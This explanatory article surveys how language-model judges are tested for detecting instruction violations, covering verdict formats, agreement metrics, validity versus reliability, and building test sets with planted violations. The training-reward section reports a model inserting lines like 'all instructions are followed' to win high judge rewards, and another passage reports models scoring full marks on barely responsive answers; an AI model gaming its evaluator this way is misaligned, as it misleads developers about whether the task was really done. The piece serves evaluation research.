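# How well language-model judges detect violations of instructions

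## What language-model judges do and what counts as a violation

A language-model judge is a language model prompted or trained to assess another model's response. Developers use judges to rate qualities such as helpfulness and safety, and to decide whether a response did what its instruction asked. An instruction often contains several requirements. A requirement that can be checked separately, such as a word limit or a tone, is a constraint, and a response that fails a constraint, even partly, commits a violation. The judge applies a rubric, which is a written criterion or set of criteria.

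Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge. They wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended questions, which have no fixed answer for a rule-based program to check against. Human raters could grade the answers, but they were slow and expensive. GPT-4 could grade as many answers as the team liked and explain each grade in writing.

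Many such verdicts now become benchmark scores. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, a judge decides at every turn whether the response satisfies each constraint that applies at that point. For *AdvancedIF*, a benchmark from Meta, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had experts write more than 1,600 prompts, each with a checklist of up to 20 criteria. OpenAI's o3-mini judges the responses. A response earns credit only if it meets every criterion, so one wrong verdict can flip the result for the whole response.

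Verdicts also serve as rewards in training. He and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with a reward of 1 when a fine-tuned judge passed every criterion and 0 otherwise, which raised the model's AdvancedIF score from 51.4 to 58.1. Early in that work, the model started adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge gave them high rewards, so the team had to add a criterion against such lines. In *Autorubric* (2026), judging with Gemini 3 Flash cost only about $12 for 50 training steps. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, and changing only the judge made the resulting scores vary widely.

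The third use is auditing. Anthropic launched an open-source toolbox called Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model simulates scenarios for the model under test, and a separate judge scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour, using a rubric that the documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, describes as consistent. *SpecEval* (2025) uses judges to check models against the behaviour specifications their own developers publish, including for qualities that are hard to define, such as empathy.

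### Three formats for a verdict

A user might give a model this instruction: "Explain why the sky is blue in at most 30 words. Use the word 'sunlight', keep a cheerful tone, and write for a seven-year-old." It has four constraints, on length, keyword, tone and audience. Here are two possible responses.

> Response A: Sunlight mixes many colours. In air, blue light undergoes Rayleigh scattering more strongly than red, so blue reaches you from everywhere. Isn't that lovely?

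> Response B: Sunlight is secretly a rainbow! Air bounces the blue part around the most, so wherever you look up, blue comes dancing down to your eyes. Hooray for the big blue sky above us all!

A judge working constraint by constraint might return these verdicts:

| Constraint | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| At most 30 words | Satisfied (24 words) | Violated (34 words) |
| Uses "sunlight" | Satisfied | Satisfied |
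| Cheerful tone | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Suits a seven-year-old | Violated ("Rayleigh scattering") | Satisfied |

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a test set for judges, scores such a checklist by dividing the number of satisfied constraints by the total. Both responses get 3/4. Under AdvancedIF's all-or-nothing rule, both get 0.

In the second format, the judge reads the instruction and one response and gives a single overall score, say 8 out of 10 for A and 9 for B. The judge often has no checklist, so it has to find the constraints as well as check them. A developer who sees only the 9 can't tell that B ran over the limit. Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores may also miss small differences between responses and may shift when the judge model changes.

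The third format is a choice between two responses, sometimes with a tie allowed. Here the judge would probably pick B, even though B did not comply. The choice doesn't show whether the winner followed the instructions, since one of two bad responses can still win. It also hides a disagreement about what "better" means, since A kept the word limit and B suited the child. When Wen and colleagues built their reference rankings, they recorded a preference only where one response did at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. By that rule, neither A nor B ranks above the other. Comparing every pair also takes many judgments, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. Eight responses make 28 pairs.

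The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) extends the scheme to judges that rank or select from longer lists. The constraint-by-constraint format is the most direct way to test whether a judge notices violations, because a tester can compare each verdict with the right one. Overall scores or choices can show this only if the responses differ in the one constraint of interest and little else.

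### What code can check and what needs interpretation

Two of the four constraints above need no judge, because a few lines of code can count words and search for "sunlight". The best-known benchmark for instructions that code can check is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They listed 25 types of instruction that a simple program can verify, including a minimum number of words, a forbidden keyword, an answer without commas and output entirely in JSON format. They then wrote 541 prompts, each with one or more of these instructions. They left out requests like "write with a funny tone" because there is no clear standard for when a response meets them.

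In 2023, under strict checking, GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the individual instructions in IFEval and all the instructions in 76.89% of the prompts. Google's smaller PaLM 2 S scored 55.76% and 43.07% on the same measures. In late 2025, He and colleagues described IFEval as saturated by frontier models, and in June 2026 the leaderboard site LLM Stats listed an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, at 0.950. According to *LIFT* (2026), a successor called IFBench uses new types of constraint to counter overfitting to the old ones. Its developer, Ai2 (2026), says the testing firm Artificial Analysis includes IFBench in its overall index of model capability.

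Code can misjudge even constraints this simple. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the formatting marks make an exact match fail. So they added a loose score, which checks eight versions of the response, with formatting marks, the first line and the last line removed in every combination, and passes the response if any version passes. But a response over its word limit can then pass because the program deleted a line. A code check also covers only its own constraint. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found frontier models getting full marks for responses that barely answered the request.

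Developers turn to a judge for constraints that take interpretation, such as those on tone and audience. Deciding whether "Rayleigh scattering" is too hard for a seven-year-old, for example, takes some idea of what seven-year-olds know. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used code to check constraints on format, vocabulary and sentence structure, and a GPT-4o-mini judge for constraints such as keeping to a given tone or supporting every claim with a reason. Where to draw this line is partly a matter of choice. The same paper used code to check "use positive language", which a program can only approximate. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gave the judge all eight of its constraint types (vocabulary, number, format, content, required components, faithfulness, factuality and style), including constraints a program could check by counting.

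For some instructions, neither method can detect a violation if the checker sees only the final text. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of telling a model to read each file individually, where the output looks the same whether or not the model did so.

### Full and partial violations

Response B is four words over its limit. A yes-or-no verdict would be the same for a 300-word response, which would also break the limit. Response A is arguably a partial violation too, since only one phrase in it would not suit a child.

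Researchers handle partial compliance in incompatible ways. In a sample checklist from He and colleagues, the instruction required headers in bold, italics and underlining; the response had them in bold only, and the expert marked the item "No". Purpura and colleagues had their judge score compliance with each constraint from 1 to 10 and then converted the scores to pass or fail at the halfway point, so a response that half-complied passed. Lee and colleagues gave partial compliance its own label, and their annotators marked 555 of 653 constraints "yes", 33 "partial" and 65 "no".

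A partial label does not record how large a violation is. For that, testers need a graded test, which uses responses with several known degrees of violation. If the limit is 30 words, for example, the responses might have 32, 40 and 60.

### Measuring a judge on 100 constraints

Testing a judge requires a reference label, which is the verdict that testers treat as correct. People may assign it, as Lee and colleagues' annotators did, code may compute it, or it may follow from how the testers made the response. For *SEQUOR*, the researchers told models to write one answer that satisfied a given constraint and another that broke it. A planted violation is one that someone puts into a response on purpose, so that testers know it is there.

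Suppose the reference labels cover 100 constraints, of which the responses satisfy 75 and violate 25. This split is realistic, since the responses in Wen and colleagues' data followed 74.6% of the constraints. A judge that marks every constraint as satisfied would match 75 of the 100 labels, so its accuracy would be 75% even though it detected no violations.

A second judge flags 15 constraints as violated. It catches 10 of the 25 real violations and raises five false alarms. It also correctly passes 70 satisfied constraints, so its accuracy is 80%. That is only five points higher than the accuracy of a judge that doesn't read the responses, even though it catches real violations. Other measures separate the two judges more clearly.

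Violation F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are right, here 10/15 or 0.67. Recall is the share of real violations that the judge flags, here 10/25 or 0.40. The first judge's violation F1 is 2 × 0.67 × 0.40 / (0.67 + 0.40) = 0.50. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so high precision cannot make up for low recall. The judge that passes everything has a recall of 0 and by convention a violation F1 of 0. If F1 is computed for satisfied constraints instead, that judge scores higher than the first, 0.88 against 0.86.

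Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied constraints and its accuracy on violated ones. The second judge is right on 70 of 75 satisfied constraints (0.93) and 10 of 25 violated ones (0.40), so its balanced accuracy is 0.67. A judge that passes everything gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50.

Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between two raters, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. The second judge passes 85 constraints and flags 15. If it had assigned those verdicts at random, it would have agreed with the reference labels on 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.675 of the cases. It agreed on 0.80. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, which is (0.80 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

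It helps to add a third judge, which flags everything:

| Measure | Passes everything | Flags 15, of which 10 rightly | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 80% | 25% |
| Violation F1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |

A judge that can't tell violations from compliance can still reach a violation F1 of 0.40, as the last column shows, so 0.50 is less impressive than it looks. Violation F1 also depends on the share of violations in the test set. If the second judge checked 100 constraints with only 10 violations, and still caught 40% of them and raised false alarms at the same rate, its accuracy would rise to 88% and its violation F1 would fall to 0.40, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.67. Outright violations make up about 10% of the labels in Lee and colleagues' data and about 25% in Wen and colleagues',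 so a difference in F1 between two such test sets may come entirely from the share of violations.

All these measures compare verdicts with labels on fixed responses. Two others require editing the responses. Invariance is the share of irrelevant edits that leave the judge's verdict unchanged. If testers reword all 100 responses without affecting compliance, and the second judge repeats its earlier verdict on 94 of them, its invariance is 0.94. Sensitivity to the criterion is the share of edits changing the correct verdict that also change the judge's verdict. If testers edit 50 of the compliant responses so that each breaks its constraint, and the judge changes its verdict on 20 of them, its sensitivity is 0.40.

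The judge that passes everything has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. It is perfectly reliable, in that it always gives the same verdict on the same or an equivalent case, but it has no validity, because its verdict does not reflect the property it is meant to assess. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit fails in the opposite way, yet has a sensitivity of 1. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore report sensitivity only alongside invariance. They also note that which edits count as irrelevant depends on the criterion. Making Response B more formal does not change the correct verdict on its keyword but may reverse the correct verdict on its tone.

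Testers usually compare a judge's ranking of responses with the correct one using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a fully reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. Tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If the correct order of three responses, best first, is X, Y, Z and the judge ranks them X, Z, Y, then the judge has two pairs right (X above Y and X above Z) and one wrong (Z above Y), so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Checklist scores often tie, as A and B did at 0.75, so Wen and colleagues use tau-b, a version that adjusts for ties.

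## Why agreement with people does not show that a judge is valid

Developers usually test a judge by collecting people's verdicts on a sample of responses and counting how often the judge agrees. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight judges, measures "judgment validity" by accuracy, Cohen's kappa and rank correlation with existing labels. But a judge can agree with people on nearly every response and still miss most violations.

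*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used language models to check BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be grammatical and the other should not. The models agreed with the majority of people 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. This high agreement was easy to reach because most BLiMP pairs have no faults. But 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, and a panel of models flagged only 1.7% of all pairs, so it missed at least two-thirds of the faulty ones. The best single model at finding them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had an F1 of 0.25.

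### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory comes from psychology, education and political science, where researchers study things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence. It treats reliability and validity as separate questions. A statistical model that rates teachers by their students' test results gave a respected New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019, *Measurement and Fairness*). Teaching skill rarely changes that fast, so the score was unreliable. A measure can also be reliable but invalid, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high.

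A judge can be consistent and still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had judges choose between pairs of responses repeatedly and in both orders. Alibaba's small model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself, yet it chose the response in one of the two positions 69% of the time. A judge that ignored position would have chosen each position half the time.

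*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links reliability and validity to different kinds of error. Random errors, which differ from run to run, reduce reliability. Systematic errors reduce validity, and averaging over repeated runs does not remove them.

Agreement with people is evidence of convergent validity, which means that a new measure's results correlate with those of an older measure already shown to be valid. Convergent validity is one of seven aspects of validity that Jacobs and Wallach list, and it depends on the older measure being sound. They give the example of COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending, so it misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, which would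 give a false sense of security.

Chehbouni and colleagues see a similar problem in how researchers use SummEval, a set of human ratings of summaries. Human raters scored fluency by comparing five summaries side by side, on a scale of 1 to 5. Researchers who later checked judges against those ratings gave them other definitions of fluency, or none, and used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. Because the people and the judges followed different instructions, a correlation between their scores is hard to interpret.

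Sometimes the people hardly agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and three people rated legal reasoning about human rights cases. Agreement on how comprehensive the reasoning was came to 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the people, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33), and the study concludes that the judges shared a scoring pattern of their own. That may be right, but the average score of people who disagree this much is a poor standard, so a low correlation with it can't show that the judges were wrong.

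### Two conditions for a valid judge

Chen and colleagues define validity in terms of invariance, which they call S, and sensitivity to the criterion, which they call R. Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on a response x under a fixed criterion, and let T(x) be the same response after an edit T. Then:

> S = Pr[J(T(x)) = J(x)], over irrelevant edits
>
> R = Pr[J(T(x)) ≠ J(x)], over edits that change the correct verdict

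A valid judge must meet two conditions, S = 1 and R = 1. The size of an edit does not decide which of the two it tests. Changing "some" to "all" may reverse the correct verdict, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave it as it was. (Testers can also leave the response alone and alter the rubric.)

Earlier research on judges mostly measured S, by testing whether length, formatting or the order of the responses changed a verdict. But a judge's S does not constrain its R. Chen and colleagues prove this by constructing a judge for any two numbers s and r between 0 and 1. The judge repeats its verdict with probability s after an irrelevant edit, and switches with probability r after an edit that changes the correct verdict. The two rules never apply to the same case, so the judge has S = s and R = r.

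That judge is artificial, but more natural ones can have the same problem. For example, a judge might call a tone cheerful whenever the response contains an exclamation mark. Rewording a cheerful response doesn't change its verdict, and neither does turning the response into a bitter complaint that keeps the exclamation marks.

A single combined score cannot replace S and R. Their average, for example, is 0.5 for a judge that never changes its verdict (S = 1, R = 0), for one that changes it after every edit (S = 0, R = 1) and for one that decides by coin toss.

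The proof also suggests that common ways of making judges more reliable, such as having several of them vote, may not make them more sensitive. Chen and colleagues predicted this but had not yet tested it experimentally.

Comparing two judges on R alone can favour the worse one. Many judges give a score, and the tester chooses the cut-off that turns it into a verdict. Moving the cut-off usually raises R and lowers S, or the reverse. Suppose S and R always add up to 1 for the first judge and to 1.05 for the second. The tester might choose cut-offs that give the first judge R = 0.9 and S = 0.1, and the second R = 0.1 and S = 0.95. The first then looks nine times as sensitive, although the second is more sensitive whenever both have the same invariance, S. A fair comparison therefore uses cut-offs that give both judges the same S.

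### Seven judges on overstated scientific claims

Chen and colleagues used these measures to test whether judges notice when a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. They made two kinds of edit that should change the verdict. Suppose the evidence supports the sentence "This filter may reduce lead in the city's water." Changing "the city's water" to "drinking water" widens the claim's scope, and changing "may reduce" to "reduces" increases its strength. The irrelevant edits changed only features such as formatting, register and clause order.

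One model made the edits, a model from a second family checked them, and the judges came from other families. People decided which edits changed the correct verdict. Three annotators saw each pair of sentences with the evidence, without knowing which sentence had been edited, and any two annotators agreed 85% of the time on average. The study used people because of a result from an earlier version, in which an edit passed only if the checking model classified it as widening the claim. The model rejected all 12 strength edits that had passed the other checks, and each time its output identified the change but classified it as unimportant.

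The annotators confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to overstate a claim. They could not agree on whether adding length left a claim unchanged, so the team dropped both types of edit that added length and kept only 96 of the 190 irrelevant edits. S therefore does not measure how the judges react to padding.

Each judge gave scores, and the team applied the cut-offs, keeping S at 0.90 or above for every judge.

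| Judge | S | R, all edits | R, scope | R, strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
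| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges kept the same verdict on 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that called for a change. Repeatability did not predict sensitivity. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive judge but gave the same sentence the same score only 41% of the time, while Llama 4 Scout did so 97% of the time but detected almost none of the edits that called for a change.

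The judges detected scope edits more often than strength edits. The gap is 0.121, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.19. It is in the same direction for all seven judges, though only 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout. Edit length doesn't explain the gap, because the typical edit changed sentence length by about 5% in both groups.

The two groups overlap, however. Judges reacted to 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", and to 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. They caught 37.9% of the edits that deleted a condition and only 23.5% of those that added a word such as "substantially", although Chen and colleagues had reasoned before the experiment that a deletion leaves nothing on the page for a judge to notice. The judges seem to overlook words of degree and certainty, and the team found that grouping the edits on that basis fits the data slightly better than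 its own grouping.

All seven judges are small or low-cost models, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. GLM-4.7 Flash gave scores so coarse that only two cut-offs were usable, which may partly explain its low R. Chen and colleagues say the study covers four domains, but they name only one, scientific claims, and report no separate figures for the others.

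The study's main limitation is that it tested overclaiming in scientific sentences, not instruction following, so 0.319 is not the share of violated constraints that judges notice. Instructions usually spell out their constraints, and a missing keyword is much easier to spot than a missing "may". The method and the proof that high invariance guarantees nothing about sensitivity both carry over to instruction following. The weakness on words of degree and certainty might also carry over to constraints such as "do not overstate the evidence" or "sound urgent", but we can't tell from this study.

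### Labels that surface form can predict

Chen and colleagues also argue that earlier tests failed to expose such low sensitivity because a judge can match many of the labels in public test sets without applying the criterion.

Three simple predictors were trained on only the surface features of a response: its length, counts of things like punctuation, digits and hedging words, and short sequences of characters. They were tested on five public sets. On the four sets made up of pairs with a labelled winner, the best predictor picked the winner in 55% to 67% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The fifth set, HelpSteer2, rates responses singly and has no comparable figure. The highest result, 67.4%, was for human votes on MT-Bench, the set of chatbot answers that Zheng and colleagues introduced.

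RewardBench shows how hard it is to remove cues such as length. It was designed to keep the better response from being the longer one, so that a judge could not succeed by favouring length. As a result, a judge that always picks the shorter response is right on 59.7% of the pairs. RM-Bench, which has every response in three styles and compares across them, was the set closest to chance, at 54.7%.

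The problem can be much worse when responses are labeled by how they were made. In an earlier set by some of the same researchers, one process produced all the good responses and another produced all the bad ones. The labels may well be correct, but a surface predictor matched 99.6% of them. Planted violations carry the same risk if the edited responses share some accidental feature, such as being slightly longer.

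Human votes can follow surface features too. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length was more strongly associated with people's ratings than any other feature it examined, although its survey had not asked about length. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether the MT-Bench voters simply liked longer answers, because the longer answers may also have been better.

*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges use such cues. It used data from EmoPrefer, in which people watch a video clip and choose the better of two descriptions of the emotions in it. A simple predictor given only the length of each description and the name of the model that wrote it scored 65.8 on a weighted F1 scale of 0 to 100. A fine-tuned judge with access to the video and sound scored 66.8. The judge's score alone would not have shown that a predictor without the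 video could do almost as well. When people had preferred the description from the usually less popular model, the trained judges still chose the more popular model's description 63% to 80% of the time. These judges were small models with about 7 billion parameters, so stronger ones might do better.

Chen and colleagues propose reporting a quantity they call validation power:

> validation power = agreement among people − agreement of the best surface predictor with the labels

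High agreement between a judge and a set's labels is evidence that the judge is valid when the set's validation power is large. When it is close to zero, a predictor that ignores the criterion could agree with the labels just as well. For the public sets, the surface predictors' results are reported but agreement among people is not, so the validation power of those sets is unknown.

### Chance agreement and the choice of test items

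Raw agreement also includes matches that would happen by chance. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges with the labels in three public sets, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off or limited where possible. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, Llama 3.3 70B matched 66.4% of the labels, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. On RewardBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.90, while Qwen 3 8B had 82.9% and 0.62.

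Chance can't fully explain the study's main result, a gap of 34 to 41 points between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance. If the three possible verdicts (first response, second response or tie) were equally likely, agreement of 85% would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The reported kappas for judges with that level of agreement are near 0.48. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, and kappa apparently includes them, so the two numbers seem to cover different sets of cases. The RewardBench figures don't have this problem and show a smaller gap, of 6 to 21 points.

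A judge's results on one test set may also be a poor guide to its results on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which measures how well judges recognize correct answers.

Correcting for chance doesn't remove the effect of surface cues. On the MT-Bench votes, the surface predictor had a kappa of 0.35.

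Some researchers assess judges with reliability statistics from educational testing, several of which need no labels at all. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that these partly describe the responses in the test. One of them is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, which shows how consistently the items on a checklist rank the responses:

> KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²)

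Here K is the number of items on the checklist, pⱼ is the share of responses that pass item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The formula has no term for the judge's errors. If the responses vary widely in quality, s² is large and the coefficient rises, however good or bad the judge is.

Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that it might contain, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts on 180 of them. The reliability coefficient KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A judge that made no errors would therefore also have scored 0.52, so the figure does not show how reliable this judge is. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

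The error rate of 4.72% also combines two very different rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 10.4% of the absent claims as present, but only 0.1% of the present claims as absent. If the instruction had been to include all ten claims, the model would have missed about a tenth of the violations and raised almost no false alarms. Zhu points out that the answers repeated the checklist's sentences word for word, which made the task easier than most. On Chen and colleagues' test, the same model failed to react to 44% of the edits, so how much a judge misses depends heavily on what it is checking.

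### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement with people can still be useful evidence. Researchers have tested both surface predictors and judges on MT-Bench and RewardBench, which allows a rough check. On MT-Bench, the best surface predictor matched 67% of the votes, and Norman and colleagues' judges matched 79% to 85%. On RewardBench, the figures were 62% for the predictor and 83% to 96% for the judges. The judges must have used information that was not available to the predictors, although this doesn't show that they used the right criterion.

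S and R can't replace correct labels. A judge that got every verdict wrong, passing each violation and failing each compliant response, would have S = 1 and R = 1 and meet both of Chen and colleagues' conditions. Detecting these errors requires comparing the verdicts with correct labels. Their experiment also depended on agreement among people, since the annotators decided which edits should change the verdict.

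High accuracy guarantees high sensitivity if the test responses are suitable. Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on 100 compliant responses and on an edited version of each that contains a violation, and it misjudges 5 in each group. At most 10 of the 100 pairs contain an error. The judge was right about both responses in each of the other pairs, of which there are at least 90, so its verdict changed. In general, R is at least 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. The guarantee fails if a tester knows only the overall accuracy and the test set contains few violations, as with BLiMP.

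Agreement may also be the only practical check. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used judges to grade scientific laws that models had proposed. Without the judge, experts would have had to grade every submission. Instead, five experts labelled a sample that included 892 checks against a rubric. On those checks, GPT-5.4-mini reached a kappa of 0.82 with the experts' combined verdict. Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. Labels this consistent make it reasonable to use the judge for that rubric. Norman and colleagues likewise warn against giving up useful judges over a low kappa alone.

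Agreement with people's labels shows that a judge is valid only if those labels are sound. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that if people have no settled view on a question, a judge's agreement with their answers is meaningless. People also overlook violations, and a judge that overlooks the same ones will appear to be right.

The sample must also contain enough violations. If 5% of 200 labelled constraints are violated, a developer has only ten cases for measuring how well the judge detects violations.

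## How responses with known violations are built

To test whether a judge detects violations, testers need responses whose violations they already know. They can label violations in ordinary responses or plant violations in responses. Ordinary responses contain the mistakes that models really make, but they satisfy most of their constraints, and someone has to find the violations. Planting lets testers choose the number and kind of violations, but they usually have a model do it, and what the model writes does not always break the constraint.

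### Labelling ordinary responses

Wen and colleagues built IF-RewardBench from ordinary responses. They began with about 24,600 instructions. Some came from real applications and existing benchmarks, and others were written by models to combine constraints in complicated ways. The researchers filtered the instructions for quality and complexity, then removed by hand any with unclear or contradictory constraints. A model split each remaining instruction into a checklist, which people corrected. The finished set has 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each.

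Sixteen models wrote the responses, but all eight responses to any one instruction came from the same model. Responses from different models would also differ in style and writing quality, and a judge might prefer one for those reasons.

Twenty-two college students marked whether each response followed each constraint. Two students judged each response independently, and an inspector settled disagreements. When an instruction came with its own checking program, the team used the program's result instead.

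Programs can mislabel responses too. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), one constraint forbade a letter of the alphabet, and a program searched each response for it. The program recorded 493 failures by GPT-5.2, but 443 of these were refusals that happened to use the letter while explaining why the task was impossible. The other 50 were real attempts that broke the rule. For Claude 4.6 Opus, 156 of 189 failures were real attempts. It is debatable whether a refusal violates the constraint, but a test set that mixes refusals with failed attempts does not measure how well a judge notices mistakes in real attempts.

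Wen and colleagues then used these labels to rank the responses by the rule mentioned earlier. Let j(y, k) be 1 if response y satisfies constraint k, and 0 if it does not. Response v ranks above response u only if:

> j(v, k) ≥ j(u, k) for every constraint k
>
> j(v, k) > j(u, k) for at least one constraint k

Economists call this relation Pareto dominance. Counting satisfied constraints would be simpler, but it would rank a response that satisfies three minor constraints above one that satisfies two important ones. The Pareto rule avoids weighing constraints against each other, but it leaves many pairs of responses unranked.

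Even this rule can give a doubtful result, because the labels do not record how badly a response broke a constraint. Suppose the limit is 30 words. One response has 32 words and the wrong tone, while another has 230 words and the right tone. Both break the length limit, so the rule ranks the 230-word response higher for its tone, though many readers would disagree with that ranking.

Annotators therefore reviewed the ranked pairs and removed the ambiguous ones. They looked especially for pairs in which both responses broke the same constraint but the lower-ranked one broke it less severely. They also removed pairs that differed a lot in style, format or writing quality. A pair stayed only if two annotators agreed that its ranking was correct, and 71.2% stayed. The final set has 9,145 pairs, or about 11 per instruction.

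This makes the rankings more trustworthy, but IF-RewardBench cannot test whether judges distinguish small violations of a constraint from large ones. If two responses break the same length constraint, one with 32 words and the other with 230, and they satisfy the same other constraints, their labels are identical and the rule does not rank them.

### Asking a model to break a constraint

The simplest way to get a response with a known violation is to ask a model for one. *SEQUOR* paired 500 constraints, such as "Don't use any pronouns", with 500 everyday tasks. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 each wrote one answer meant to satisfy the constraint and one meant to violate it, for a total of 2,000 answers. The reference label is whichever of the two the model was told to write, and the researchers inspected a subset by hand.

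This method tends to produce blatant violations. A model that is trying to avoid pronouns may use one by mistake, but a model told to violate the rule will probably use them throughout. The four judges the team tested caught about 98% of the violations, which suggests that most were easy to see.

The labels on the compliant answers may be less reliable, because following a constraint is harder than breaking it. If an answer that was supposed to avoid pronouns contains one, it is still labeled "satisfied", and a judge that notices the pronoun is marked wrong. The judges accepted only 85% to 91% of the answers labeled "satisfied", and some of their rejections may have been correct.

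The choice of constraints also favoured the judges. To exclude subjective constraints, the team kept only those on which three models gave the same verdict in at least 70% of sampled tasks. Those three models were among the four judges later tested.

### Altering the instruction

Testers can get subtler violations by changing a rule and having a model follow the changed version. Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *TOD-ProcBench*, did this with customer-service chats that people had written. They used a model to turn the chats into 55 documents of if-then rules, one for each type of request, and took the human agents' replies as examples of compliance. They made the violating replies in four steps:

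1. A model finds the rule that the human agent's reply followed.
2. A model alters the rule. It may change a number, replace an action with its opposite or with another action, or swap in an action that belongs to a different condition, such as giving a gold member the standard return terms.
3. A model receives the chat, both versions of the rule and the original reply. It revises the reply as little as possible, so that the reply follows the altered rule.
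4. A model checks that the new reply does not entail the original one. If it did, the new reply might still comply.

In one example, a customer's order has not arrived. The rule is to explain that orders can take up to 7 days, but the altered reply gives 11 business days. A real agent could easily make that mistake, and a judge can catch it only by comparing the number with the rule.

Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLIBENCH*, extended the method to whole conversations in airline, healthcare and insurance call centres. They took guidelines from real companies, expanded them with a model, and had a model write altered versions. Each alteration had to change something visible in the agent's words, not just the phrasing, and had to be incompatible with the original. For example, "provide at most 3 options" could not be changed to "provide only 2 options", because an agent who offers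 two satisfies both.

The team then replaced 30% of the guidelines in a workflow with altered versions, and half the time also replaced a guideline that applies only under a certain condition. One model played the customer and steered the conversation towards the altered guidelines. Another chose which guideline applied at each turn, and a third wrote the agent's reply. A turn counts as a violation if its guideline was altered, so the labels also show which guideline the agent broke and where. The 318 conversations average 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations.

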